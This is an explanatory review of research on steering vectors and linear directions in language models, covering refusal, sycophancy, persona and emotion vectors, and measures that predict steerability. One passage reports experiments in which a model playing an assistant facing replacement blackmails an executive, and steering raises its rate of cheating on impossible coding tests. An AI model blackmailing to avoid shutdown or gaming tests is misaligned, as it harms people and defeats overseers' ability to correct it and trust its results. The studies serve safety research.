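Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions that lack essential details. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance, drawn from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person ("humanizing" requests). The eleventh category comes from a benchmark for unwarranted refusals.

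Each category's direction was a difference-in-means vector, computed from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and the unwarranted-refusal benchmark, to 0.92, between crime and hate speech. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions estimated from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests formed another.

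Joad and colleagues then added each vector while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. The results for five of Gemma's directions show both the similarities and the differences:

| Direction added | Cosine with crime direction | Harmful / benign refused, moderate strength | Harmful / benign refused, high strength | Most common style of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1.00 | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | safety (88%) |
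| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | safety (100%) |
| Humanizing | 0.41 | 95% / 38% | 100% / 97% | lack of ability (100%) |
| Unsupported | 0.48 | 91% / 38% | 99% / 96% | lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 92% / 38% | 98% / 88% | unclear request (76%) |

At high strength the model refuses nearly everything, which hides differences between the directions, so the comparison at moderate strength is more informative. There, the crime and humanizing vectors produce very different rates of unwarranted refusal, but this seems to reflect how strongly each vector acts. When the researchers doubled the strength of the humanizing vector, the model refused 100% of harmful requests and 66% of benign ones, almost the same as with the crime vector at the original strength. The two vectors therefore produce nearly the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusal,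 even though their cosine similarity is only 0.41.

The results at low steering strengths are harder to interpret. The test set was designed to give a 50% refusal rate on benign requests without steering, but Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of them at its lowest listed strength. That doesn't fit the paper's description of both refusal rates rising with strength.

The vectors did change how the model refused. Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the humanizing vector, it replied that it was an AI and not a person. With the incomplete-request vector, it said it didn't understand, and with the advice vector, it added that it was not a lawyer. The effect was less consistent in the other models. In Qwen, the humanizing vector mostly produced safety-style refusals, and the incomplete-request vector often didn't produce a refusal.

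### Topic or type of refusal?

The categories' prompts also differ in subject, which could account for some of the geometry. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and rebuilt the vectors. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects in the intended direction, and two had none. These results support the view that the vectors partly track the reason for refusing, but hardly support the researchers' stronger conclusion that the vectors primarily track it.

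Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more tightly for topic. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't reveal, such as a real person's phone number. The other two are versions the model can answer. In six models, the refusal directions for lack of knowledge and for safety had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most similar.

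These figures are well above the table's 0.41 and 0.48 for two comparable pairs. Mismatched prompts may therefore explain part of the distance between Joad and colleagues' categories, although choosing the layer with the best agreement also tends to raise the figures. Even with matched prompts, the directions are not identical. Son and colleagues describe a process in which earlier layers commit the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

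### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different vectors have such similar effects. For Gemma, the autoencoder had 16,384 features at each of three layers. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and the researchers call these the shared core. The remaining features appeared in fewer lists and often matched a particular domain or style, such as requests to transcribe audio.

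Two directions can use the same features and still point different ways. If one category combines two orthogonal features in the proportions (3,1) and another combines them in (1,3), the cosine between their directions is 6/10 = 0.6. Joad and colleagues conclude that the category directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. Steering with an average of ten top-ranked features produced the familiar rise in both kinds of refusal, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

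The core is probably smaller than reported. Ten of the 11 categories share a pool of benign prompts, so a feature rarely active on those prompts is more likely to appear in all ten lists. The core features also don't have fixed meanings. One received the label "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "Malware and doxxing requests" on the crime data.

Still, the shared core suggests how a single direction could control refusal even though many features contribute to it. If later layers respond to roughly a weighted sum of these features, as in the toy example, any vector that raises the sum will cause refusal if it is strong enough, and vectors less aligned with the weights will need more strength. This is an inference from the steering results, but it fits the humanizing vector's weaker effect. Features outside the core can affect the wording of a refusal without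 much affecting whether the model refuses.

### Which of the four claims hold

The claim that adding a direction produces refusal has the best support. It held in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested and for most of the category vectors in the later study. However, this shows only that adding a direction is sufficient to produce refusal, and many different directions are sufficient.

Removing a single direction stops many models from refusing most harmful requests, but it doesn't stop refusal in general. When Joad and colleagues ablated one safety-derived direction, Gemma stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined 34% to 45% of those classed as humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported. The 11 category directions were even less necessary for refusal. Adding any one of them caused refusal, but when they were ablated one at a time, ten of the 11 changed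 fewer than 5% of Gemma's refusals.

Probes can also read refusal along a direction, but their accuracy depends on the kind of refusal. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish requests that the model should refuse from matched ones that it should answer. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge. Probes trained on refusals for lack of knowledge were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor built from one kind of refusal could therefore miss much of another.

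The strongest claim, that one direction does all of this in every context, is false. Even within one model, the directions differ by category, though they share a component that transfers between them. Reblitz-Richardson also found that in GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, the written reasoning could lead the model toward or away from refusing, so an activation recorded before the reasoning starts does not necessarily determine whether the model refuses.

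## Are sycophancy and other traits single directions?

The word "sycophancy" covers agreeing with a false claim, flattering the user, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. All of these please the user, but a model could produce them in unrelated ways. Panickssery and colleagues changed sycophantic behavior in their test by steering with one vector, but this doesn't show that all forms of sycophancy share a direction.

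### Persona vectors

The broadest support for one direction per trait comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. In their method, a language model turns a plain-language description of a trait into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The persona vector is the difference-in-means vector for the responses to the two kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

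*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied a version of this method to 53 traits, from sarcasm to a teacher's patience, in two open models. A language model scored how strongly each trait appeared in the responses, from 0 to 100. A trait counted as steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points at the highest steering strength. It counted as natural if it already scored at least 70 and rose by no more than 10, and as intractable if it started low and stayed there. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and five, and the researchers couldn't build a vector for "evil" because the model refused to write the examples. Sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration were among the traits whose scores changed most.

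Many broad traits therefore have a usable direction. The results for the natural traits don't show whether they have one, because a trait that scores 95 can rise by only five points and the study didn't systematically subtract the vectors. A ten-point change is also weak evidence without random vectors for comparison, since any disturbance might change the scores somewhat. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores for its personality vectors rise steadily with steering strength, but "dependable" had little room to rise and "self-interested" changed little even under strong steering.

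Traits with separate vectors aren't necessarily independent. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. Some interference is likely if trait vectors are mixtures of a few shared directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the vectors for 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", differed mainly along a handful of directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona vector as useful for steering and as a summary, but not as a complete account of the mechanism.

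### Emotion concepts in a production model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions with large effects in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

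In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The researchers also used coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, steering at twice the strength used in the blackmail test. The cheating rate was about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it.

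These results for emotion vectors are some of the strongest positive results for any broad concept, but they don't identify a single direction for each behavior. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting any of them made the model harsher. Adding the "angry" vector increased blackmail only up to a point. Beyond that, the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

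Sofroniew and colleagues found that even a single emotion had more than one direction. When they varied the emotions of two speakers independently, they got one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. The same two sets worked for the user, the assistant and characters with ordinary names. Anyone building a probe for anger therefore has to decide whose anger it should detect.

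### Agreement, truth and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and both from genuine agreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement; if the user believes it is 6, answering 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is praise, whatever answer the model gives. The researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response included praise, across nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that wrong answers due to ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy.

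In Qwen3-30B, the difference-in-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The two directions became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Other models, including Llama and GPT-OSS models, showed the same pattern.

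Steering was also selective. On average across Qwen's layers, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and the most affected other behavior by 1.0. The figures were 8.7 and 0.4 for genuine agreement, and 9.3 and 0.4 for praise. The largest side effect was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

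The numbers for the two kinds of agreement are weaker evidence than they look, because a single "agree with the user" direction would have given much the same result. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers then added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one. Adding a single agreement direction could increase only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and subtracting it could reduce only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

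A harder test, which used questions about common misconceptions, is more convincing because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its responses. In this test, the sycophantic vector's effect on its target was 4.5 times its largest side effect, and the genuine vector's was 2.9 times. The researchers had no comparable test for praise because they lacked a natural benchmark and had inserted the praise into their training examples themselves.

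One direction for agreement and another for truth could also produce the observed pattern, even though neither is specific to sycophancy. This explains the low cosine more simply than a dedicated direction for sycophantic agreement does. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and the second is 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. Genuine agreement is at (1,1), sycophantic agreement at (1,−1), and the two kinds of disagreement at (−1,1) and (−1,−1). Subtracting the average of the other three points from each kind of agreement gives (4/3, 4/3) and (4/3, −4/3), which have a cosine of 0. In an early layer that encodes only agreement, the cosine would be 1.

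### Facts and opinions in two models

Agreement with a mistaken user may divide further, in ways that vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant corrected the claim or stayed neutral, and the user pushed back. For each subtype and model, the researchers collected 500 replies in which the assistant gave in and 500 in which it didn't.

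They trained probes on one subtype and tested them on both. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurement | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, on facts / opinions | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.92 |
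| Probe trained on both, on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy nearly share a direction in Gemma but not in Llama. The steering results are consistent with this. Across the range of strengths tested in Llama, the factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by 11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other subtype as on its own.

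Detecting a behavior with a single direction is different from steering it with one. In Llama, the probe trained on both subtypes scored 0.92 on each, so one direction can detect both even though their steering vectors are almost at right angles.

Baez and colleagues also tested whether two vectors reduce sycophancy in Llama more than one does. With a single vector built from both subtypes, the lowest sycophancy rates they reached without too many unclassifiable replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With separate vectors at independently chosen strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Choosing two strengths meant trying more combinations, which favors lower minimums, so the two-point drop for facts means little, but the seven-point drop for opinions is more substantial. We can't tell from this study why the models differ, because they come from different companies and also differ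 in size and training.

### A shared axis with differences around it

Subtypes can also share one strong direction and differ in weaker ones. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for this structure in Gemma 2 9B. They used three system prompts to make the model play a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and a fourth to make it play a balanced, honest person. For each of 948 situations, they subtracted the model's activation under the honest persona from its activation under each of the other three. For each of those three personas, they then found the 50 directions along which these differences varied most.

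They compared two such subspaces using principal angles. The calculation first finds the pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace, with the highest cosine between them. It then repeats the search among vectors at right angles to those already chosen. For example, the floor and a wall of a room have cosines of 1 and 0, because they share the direction of the line where they meet and their other directions are perpendicular.

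At layer 18, the highest cosines were close to 1 for every pair of personas, and the shared directions accounted for about 40% of the variance in the differences. Of the 50 cosines, 17 exceeded 0.9 for warmth and conflict avoidance, but only eight did for approval and conflict avoidance. If this is right, one vector along the shared axis would increase all three kinds of agreement but couldn't turn one kind into another, because the distinctions between them lie in other directions. Jain and colleagues did not test this by steering.

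Part of the shared axis comes from the method, because all three differences subtract the same honest-persona activation. Even if the four activations had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the differences would have cosines of 0.5 with each other. The average differences had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87, so the subtraction probably doesn't explain all the overlap.

The separation between the personas may also partly reflect their system prompts, since different prompts leave different traces in the activations. Probes still separated the three kinds of agreement with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 when the persona prompts were replaced by situations chosen to invite each kind, though the wording of those situations may have helped. In the paper's experiments, the three kinds of agreement mostly used the same attention heads, although its abstract mentions "distinct attention circuitry".

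### Attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user doubts it. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream detected this with up to 99.6% accuracy. Each layer also has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the researchers probed each head separately, only a few, mostly in the middle layers, carried a strong signal. During the second answer, these heads drew mainly on the user's objection and the model's apology.

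Steering the selected heads reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned, from 40.7% to 34.4%, and reduced Llama 3.2 3B's share from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering the residual stream instead gave rates of 41.2% for Gemma and 44.2% for Llama. Random vectors in the attention heads also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may be a general effect of disturbing the heads. On two other question sets, head steering reduced the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

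A trait localized in attention heads can also correspond to a direction in the residual stream. A Llama model applies a linear map to the outputs of each layer's heads and adds the result to the residual stream. Adding fixed vectors to the outputs of several heads is therefore the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer involved. Genadi and colleagues seem to have found better vectors using the heads than using a probe on the whole stream.

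These vectors also differ from an earlier "truthful" direction. The cosine similarity between the two, computed for each attention head, averaged −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in. This suggests that knowing the answer and sticking to it depend on partly separate parts of the activation.

### Vectors that were never about sycophancy

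In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors not built for that purpose. They took vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from a library released with *The Assistant Axis* (2026). For comparison, they built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 labeled pairs, using Panickssery and colleagues' method. In each test question, the user stated a philosophical opinion, and the researchers measured the log-odds of the answer that matched it.

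On average, the role vectors lowered these log-odds 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet their cosines with the targeted vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. As in the toy example of refusal, even orthogonal vectors can both raise the one quantity that the model's answer depends on. So a low cosine between two subtypes of sycophancy doesn't prove that they have separate mechanisms.

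The result for Gemma is more reliable than the one for Qwen. In Gemma, the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors of the same length. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Kelkar and colleagues still needed sycophancy data to choose the steering strengths, and a role's name did not reliably predict its vector's effect. Vectors for Peacekeeper and similar roles did not consistently increase sycophancy. Adding the Scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting it did.

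### What a mixed dataset produces

Whoever assembles examples of "sycophancy" also decides how much of each subtype goes into the vector. If the subtypes occur in the same proportions among the positive and negative examples, the difference-in-means vector is a weighted average of the subtypes' own vectors. For two subtypes in equal proportions, whose vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of c, the average has a cosine of

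√((1 + c) / 2)

with each. Using the cosines that Baez and colleagues measured, this is 0.96 in Gemma and 0.67 in Llama. In Gemma the average is almost the same as either vector, so the single label costs little. In Llama it matches neither, although it overlaps enough with both to influence them. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier sycophancy vectors worked without distinguishing subtypes.

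If one subtype is more common in the examples, the average vector is closer to that subtype's vector. For example, if two subtypes have orthogonal vectors of equal length and one supplies 90% of the examples, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that subtype's vector and 0.11 with the other. A test set with the same proportions would hide the problem. If the proportions differ between positive and negative examples, the vector also reflects other differences between the subtypes, such as their topics.

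The choice of negative examples also matters. In the example with coordinates for agreement and truth, sycophantic agreement was at (1,−1). An obvious contrastive pair sets it against a response that disagrees with the same false claim, at (−1,−1). The difference is (2,0), the direction for agreement in general. Subtracting that vector would make the model less likely to accept users' mistakes, but also less likely to agree with users who are right.

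## Can geometry predict whether a direction will steer?

A vector built from well-matched contrastive pairs can still fail to steer, and researchers usually discover this only after trying it at many layers and strengths. Judging the vector from the activations that produced it would take less work, so several groups have looked for a measurement of those activations that predicts whether the vector will steer.

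### Effects that go the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used Panickssery and colleagues' method to build vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested the vectors on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. On each question, they measured the model's preference as the log-odds of the answer that matches the behavior over the one that doesn't. They averaged this preference over the questions at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fitted a line to the averages. The steerability is the slope of that line. For example, if the average preference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5, which means that one more unit of steering multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 4.5.

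An average slope can hide opposite effects. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the steerability is 1, although the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found wide variation between questions for every behavior, and in several datasets steering moved almost half of the questions the wrong way.

Some of this variation came from the answer format. On the corrigibility questions, for instance, the vector worked better when the answer matching the behavior was B than when it was A. Balancing the letters in the data keeps them out of the average vector, but it doesn't make the model equally responsive to a push toward A or B. In some datasets, the format explained little of the variation, most of which remained unexplained.

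Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.77. (Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, while the ordinary correlation, r, also depends on their sizes.) Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behavior had only one dataset, so we can't tell from this result whether steerability depends on the behavior itself or on the examples used to represent it.

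They suggest three reasons why steering failed for some behaviors: the dataset may be too small or of poor quality, the model may not represent the behavior linearly, or it may represent the behavior as several separate ones. A data problem would be an estimation failure, where a suitable direction exists but the examples yielded a different one, and better data can fix it. The other two would be representation failures, which better data can't fix because no single direction is suitable.

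### Five measurements

Write Δᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair i, and μ for the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The first measurement is a form of directional consistency, the mean cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector:

mean cosine = average over pairs of (Δᵢ · μ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖μ‖).

It is slightly above zero even for random differences, because each difference is included in the average. For 250 random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is about 0.06.

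The discriminability index, d′, measures separability along the steering vector. Project every activation onto the vector, then divide the distance between the two groups' means by their typical standard deviation:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

The plus signs refer to activations with the behavior and the minus signs to those without it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that counts variation in every direction:

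SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻).

Here Tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates within a group.

They also use manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two clouds of activations. Calculating it involves projecting both clouds onto randomly chosen subspaces and checking whether a flat boundary still separates them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical dimension as the smallest number of dimensions at which this succeeds at least half the time. Capacity is the number of clouds divided by the critical dimension, so two clouds have a capacity of 0.2 if their critical dimension is 10, and 0.02 if it is 100.

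Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a set of points, here the differences Δᵢ. Bhattarai and Alhanai estimate it with the method from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest. In a set of dimension m, the share of points whose ratio exceeds t is t⁻ᵐ, according to the summary in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). The ratio is therefore above 2 for about half the points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand in a ten-dimensional set. The estimator finds the m that best fits the observed ratios.

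### How the measurements can disagree

Suppose the two groups' means are 2 apart, each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them, and each has a total variance of 8. Then

d′ = 2 / 0.5 = 4 and SNR = 2² / (8 + 8) = 0.25.

A d′ of 4 means the two groups are almost completely separated. If the projections follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies only about 2% of them. The signal-to-noise ratio is still low because nearly all the variance lies in other directions. This would happen if each activation had 32 coordinates, each with a variance of 0.25, and only one of them distinguished the groups. Adding coordinates unrelated to the behavior would lower the ratio further without changing d′.

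The mean cosine depends on how the activations are paired, so these numbers alone don't determine it. If the two members of each pair vary independently, a typical difference has a length of about √20, and the mean cosine is about 2/√20 = 0.45. If they share all their variation, for instance because it all comes from the question they have in common, every difference is the same vector and the mean cosine is 1. Re-pairing the activations changes the mean cosine, but not the steering vector, d′ or the signal-to-noise ratio.

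Intrinsic dimension can be high when differences share a direction and low when they don't. If the differences scatter slightly around one long vector, in hundreds of directions, their intrinsic dimension is high even though they all point in nearly the same direction. If they lie along a single line but half point the opposite way, their intrinsic dimension is 1, but they cancel out when averaged. A circle also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although no straight line contains it. Geodesic distortion, which compares distances along a surface with straight-line distances, would detect the circle's curvature.

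### Thirty-six behaviors in one model

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the mean cosine and d′ on 36 multiple-choice datasets at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with a higher mean cosine or d′ had larger average effects and fewer of these reversals. The two groups of activations didn't overlap along the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, but overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

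Part of the link between mean cosine and effect size may come from the length of the steering vector μ. The average projection of the differences onto μ equals ‖μ‖. If all the differences have length L, their mean cosine with μ is therefore ‖μ‖/L, so the less they align, the shorter the vector. Braun's thesis, which extends the paper, reports that the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since every dataset used the same multiplier, the vector added in the least steerable datasets was shorter relative to their differences.

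Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much length matters. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because both measurements also predicted the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Shortening a vector weakens its effect but doesn't reverse it, as long as the model responds roughly in proportion to the vector's length.

Braun and colleagues also tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. They compared seven types, which varied in whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or an answer already filled in. For the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their average effects were similar. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how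 the model represents the behavior, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix it.

The same experiment is a reason not to treat the mean cosine as a target. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely, but didn't make steering clearly better. This could happen if the prompts add the same component to every difference. In the toy example with answer letters, the differences were (2,2) and (2,−2), with a cosine of 0. If an instruction adds a third coordinate of 6 to both, they become (2,2,6) and (2,−2,6), and the cosine rises to 0.82 although the part that concerns the behavior hasn't changed.

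A higher mean cosine predicted better steering when Braun compared behaviors, but not when he compared prompts for the same behavior. That fits his caution that the relationship is only a correlation. He suggests that a coherent linear representation of the behavior may produce both the high mean cosine and the successful steering.

### Six models and 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personality and opinions, truthfulness, and safety. They calculated steerability as Tan and colleagues did, and treated each pair of dataset and layer as one observation. Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for 58% of its variance.

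They also controlled for the dataset and the layer separately. Controlling for the dataset, by subtracting each dataset's average, shows whether a measurement identifies the better layers for steering a given behavior. Controlling for the layer shows whether it identifies the more steerable behaviors at a given layer.

| Measurement | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
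|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean cosine | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The paper calls the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but its lead over the mean cosine is small, and the mean cosine did slightly better by rank correlation in all six models. The rank correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio also fell to 0.56 after controlling for the dataset, so the ratio ranks layers less well than the table suggests. Because neighboring layers have similar activations, the combinations of dataset and layer are not fully independent observations, and the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

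Intrinsic dimension predicted steerability poorly throughout. The correlation was positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets but negative for the personality datasets, and it nearly vanished after controlling for the layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai think intrinsic dimension mainly tracks how the geometry changes from layer to layer.

They also tested the two parts of the signal-to-noise ratio separately on the personality datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the squared length of the steering vector alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72. In the two Llama models, that correlation was close to zero (−0.03 and 0.12), but the full ratio still correlated at 0.70 and 0.65, so vector length can't explain the result in every model.

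### A badly estimated direction or none at all

To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations by summing overlapping feature directions, including a known target direction, v₀. On average, v₀ was stronger in the positive examples than in the negative ones, while the other features varied in the same way in both groups. For each setting, they drew 400 pairs, calculated the steering vector and measured its cosine similarity with v₀. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, 0.90 with the mean cosine and 0.43 with manifold capacity. The signal-to-noise ratio was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33), and not at all to the greatest overlap between any two features.

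They conclude that the ratio predicts steerability because it tracks how well the steering vector recovers the true direction. In their artificial data, however, a strong correlation follows almost directly from the arithmetic. With n pairs, random errors in the two group averages add about (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n to the squared length of μ, and the rest of μ lies along v₀. The cosine between μ and v₀ is therefore approximately

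√(1 − 1/(n × SNR)).

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.025 gives a cosine of 0.95 and a ratio of 0.005 gives 0.71. The number of active features matters mainly because having more of them adds variance.

The calculation assumes that a true direction exists and that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. Either assumption can fail for a real behavior. The signal-to-noise ratio and d′ can both look excellent even when the behavior has no single direction. In the earlier example, activations without the behavior are at (0,0) and those with it are split equally between (2,0) and (0,2). The signal-to-noise ratio is 1, four times higher than in the example with 32 coordinates, and d′ is infinite because the projections within each group are identical.

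A systematic difference between the groups can also raise the ratio while turning the vector away from the behavior's direction. In the example with an added instruction, the average difference changes from (2,0,0) to (2,0,6). Its squared length rises from 4 to 40, but its cosine with the original direction falls from 1 to 0.32. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct this. So a high ratio doesn't guarantee a good direction. If the ratio is low, we can't tell from it whether the direction was badly estimated or never existed.

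Braun's thesis provides evidence against one kind of estimation failure, having too few examples. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all 500. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which inflates the cosine, but pure noise would still give only about 0.55. The vectors also needed more pairs to stabilize for the less steerable behaviors, as one would expect if the differences within their pairs agree less with each other. With 250 pairs, then, random error is unlikely to be why most of these behaviors steer badly.

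That leaves systematic estimation errors and representation failures. The seven types of prompt gave similar results, which favors a representation failure, because a mistake peculiar to one type should disappear with another. But all seven used the same source questions, layer and multiple-choice test, so a bias in any of these would affect all the vectors.

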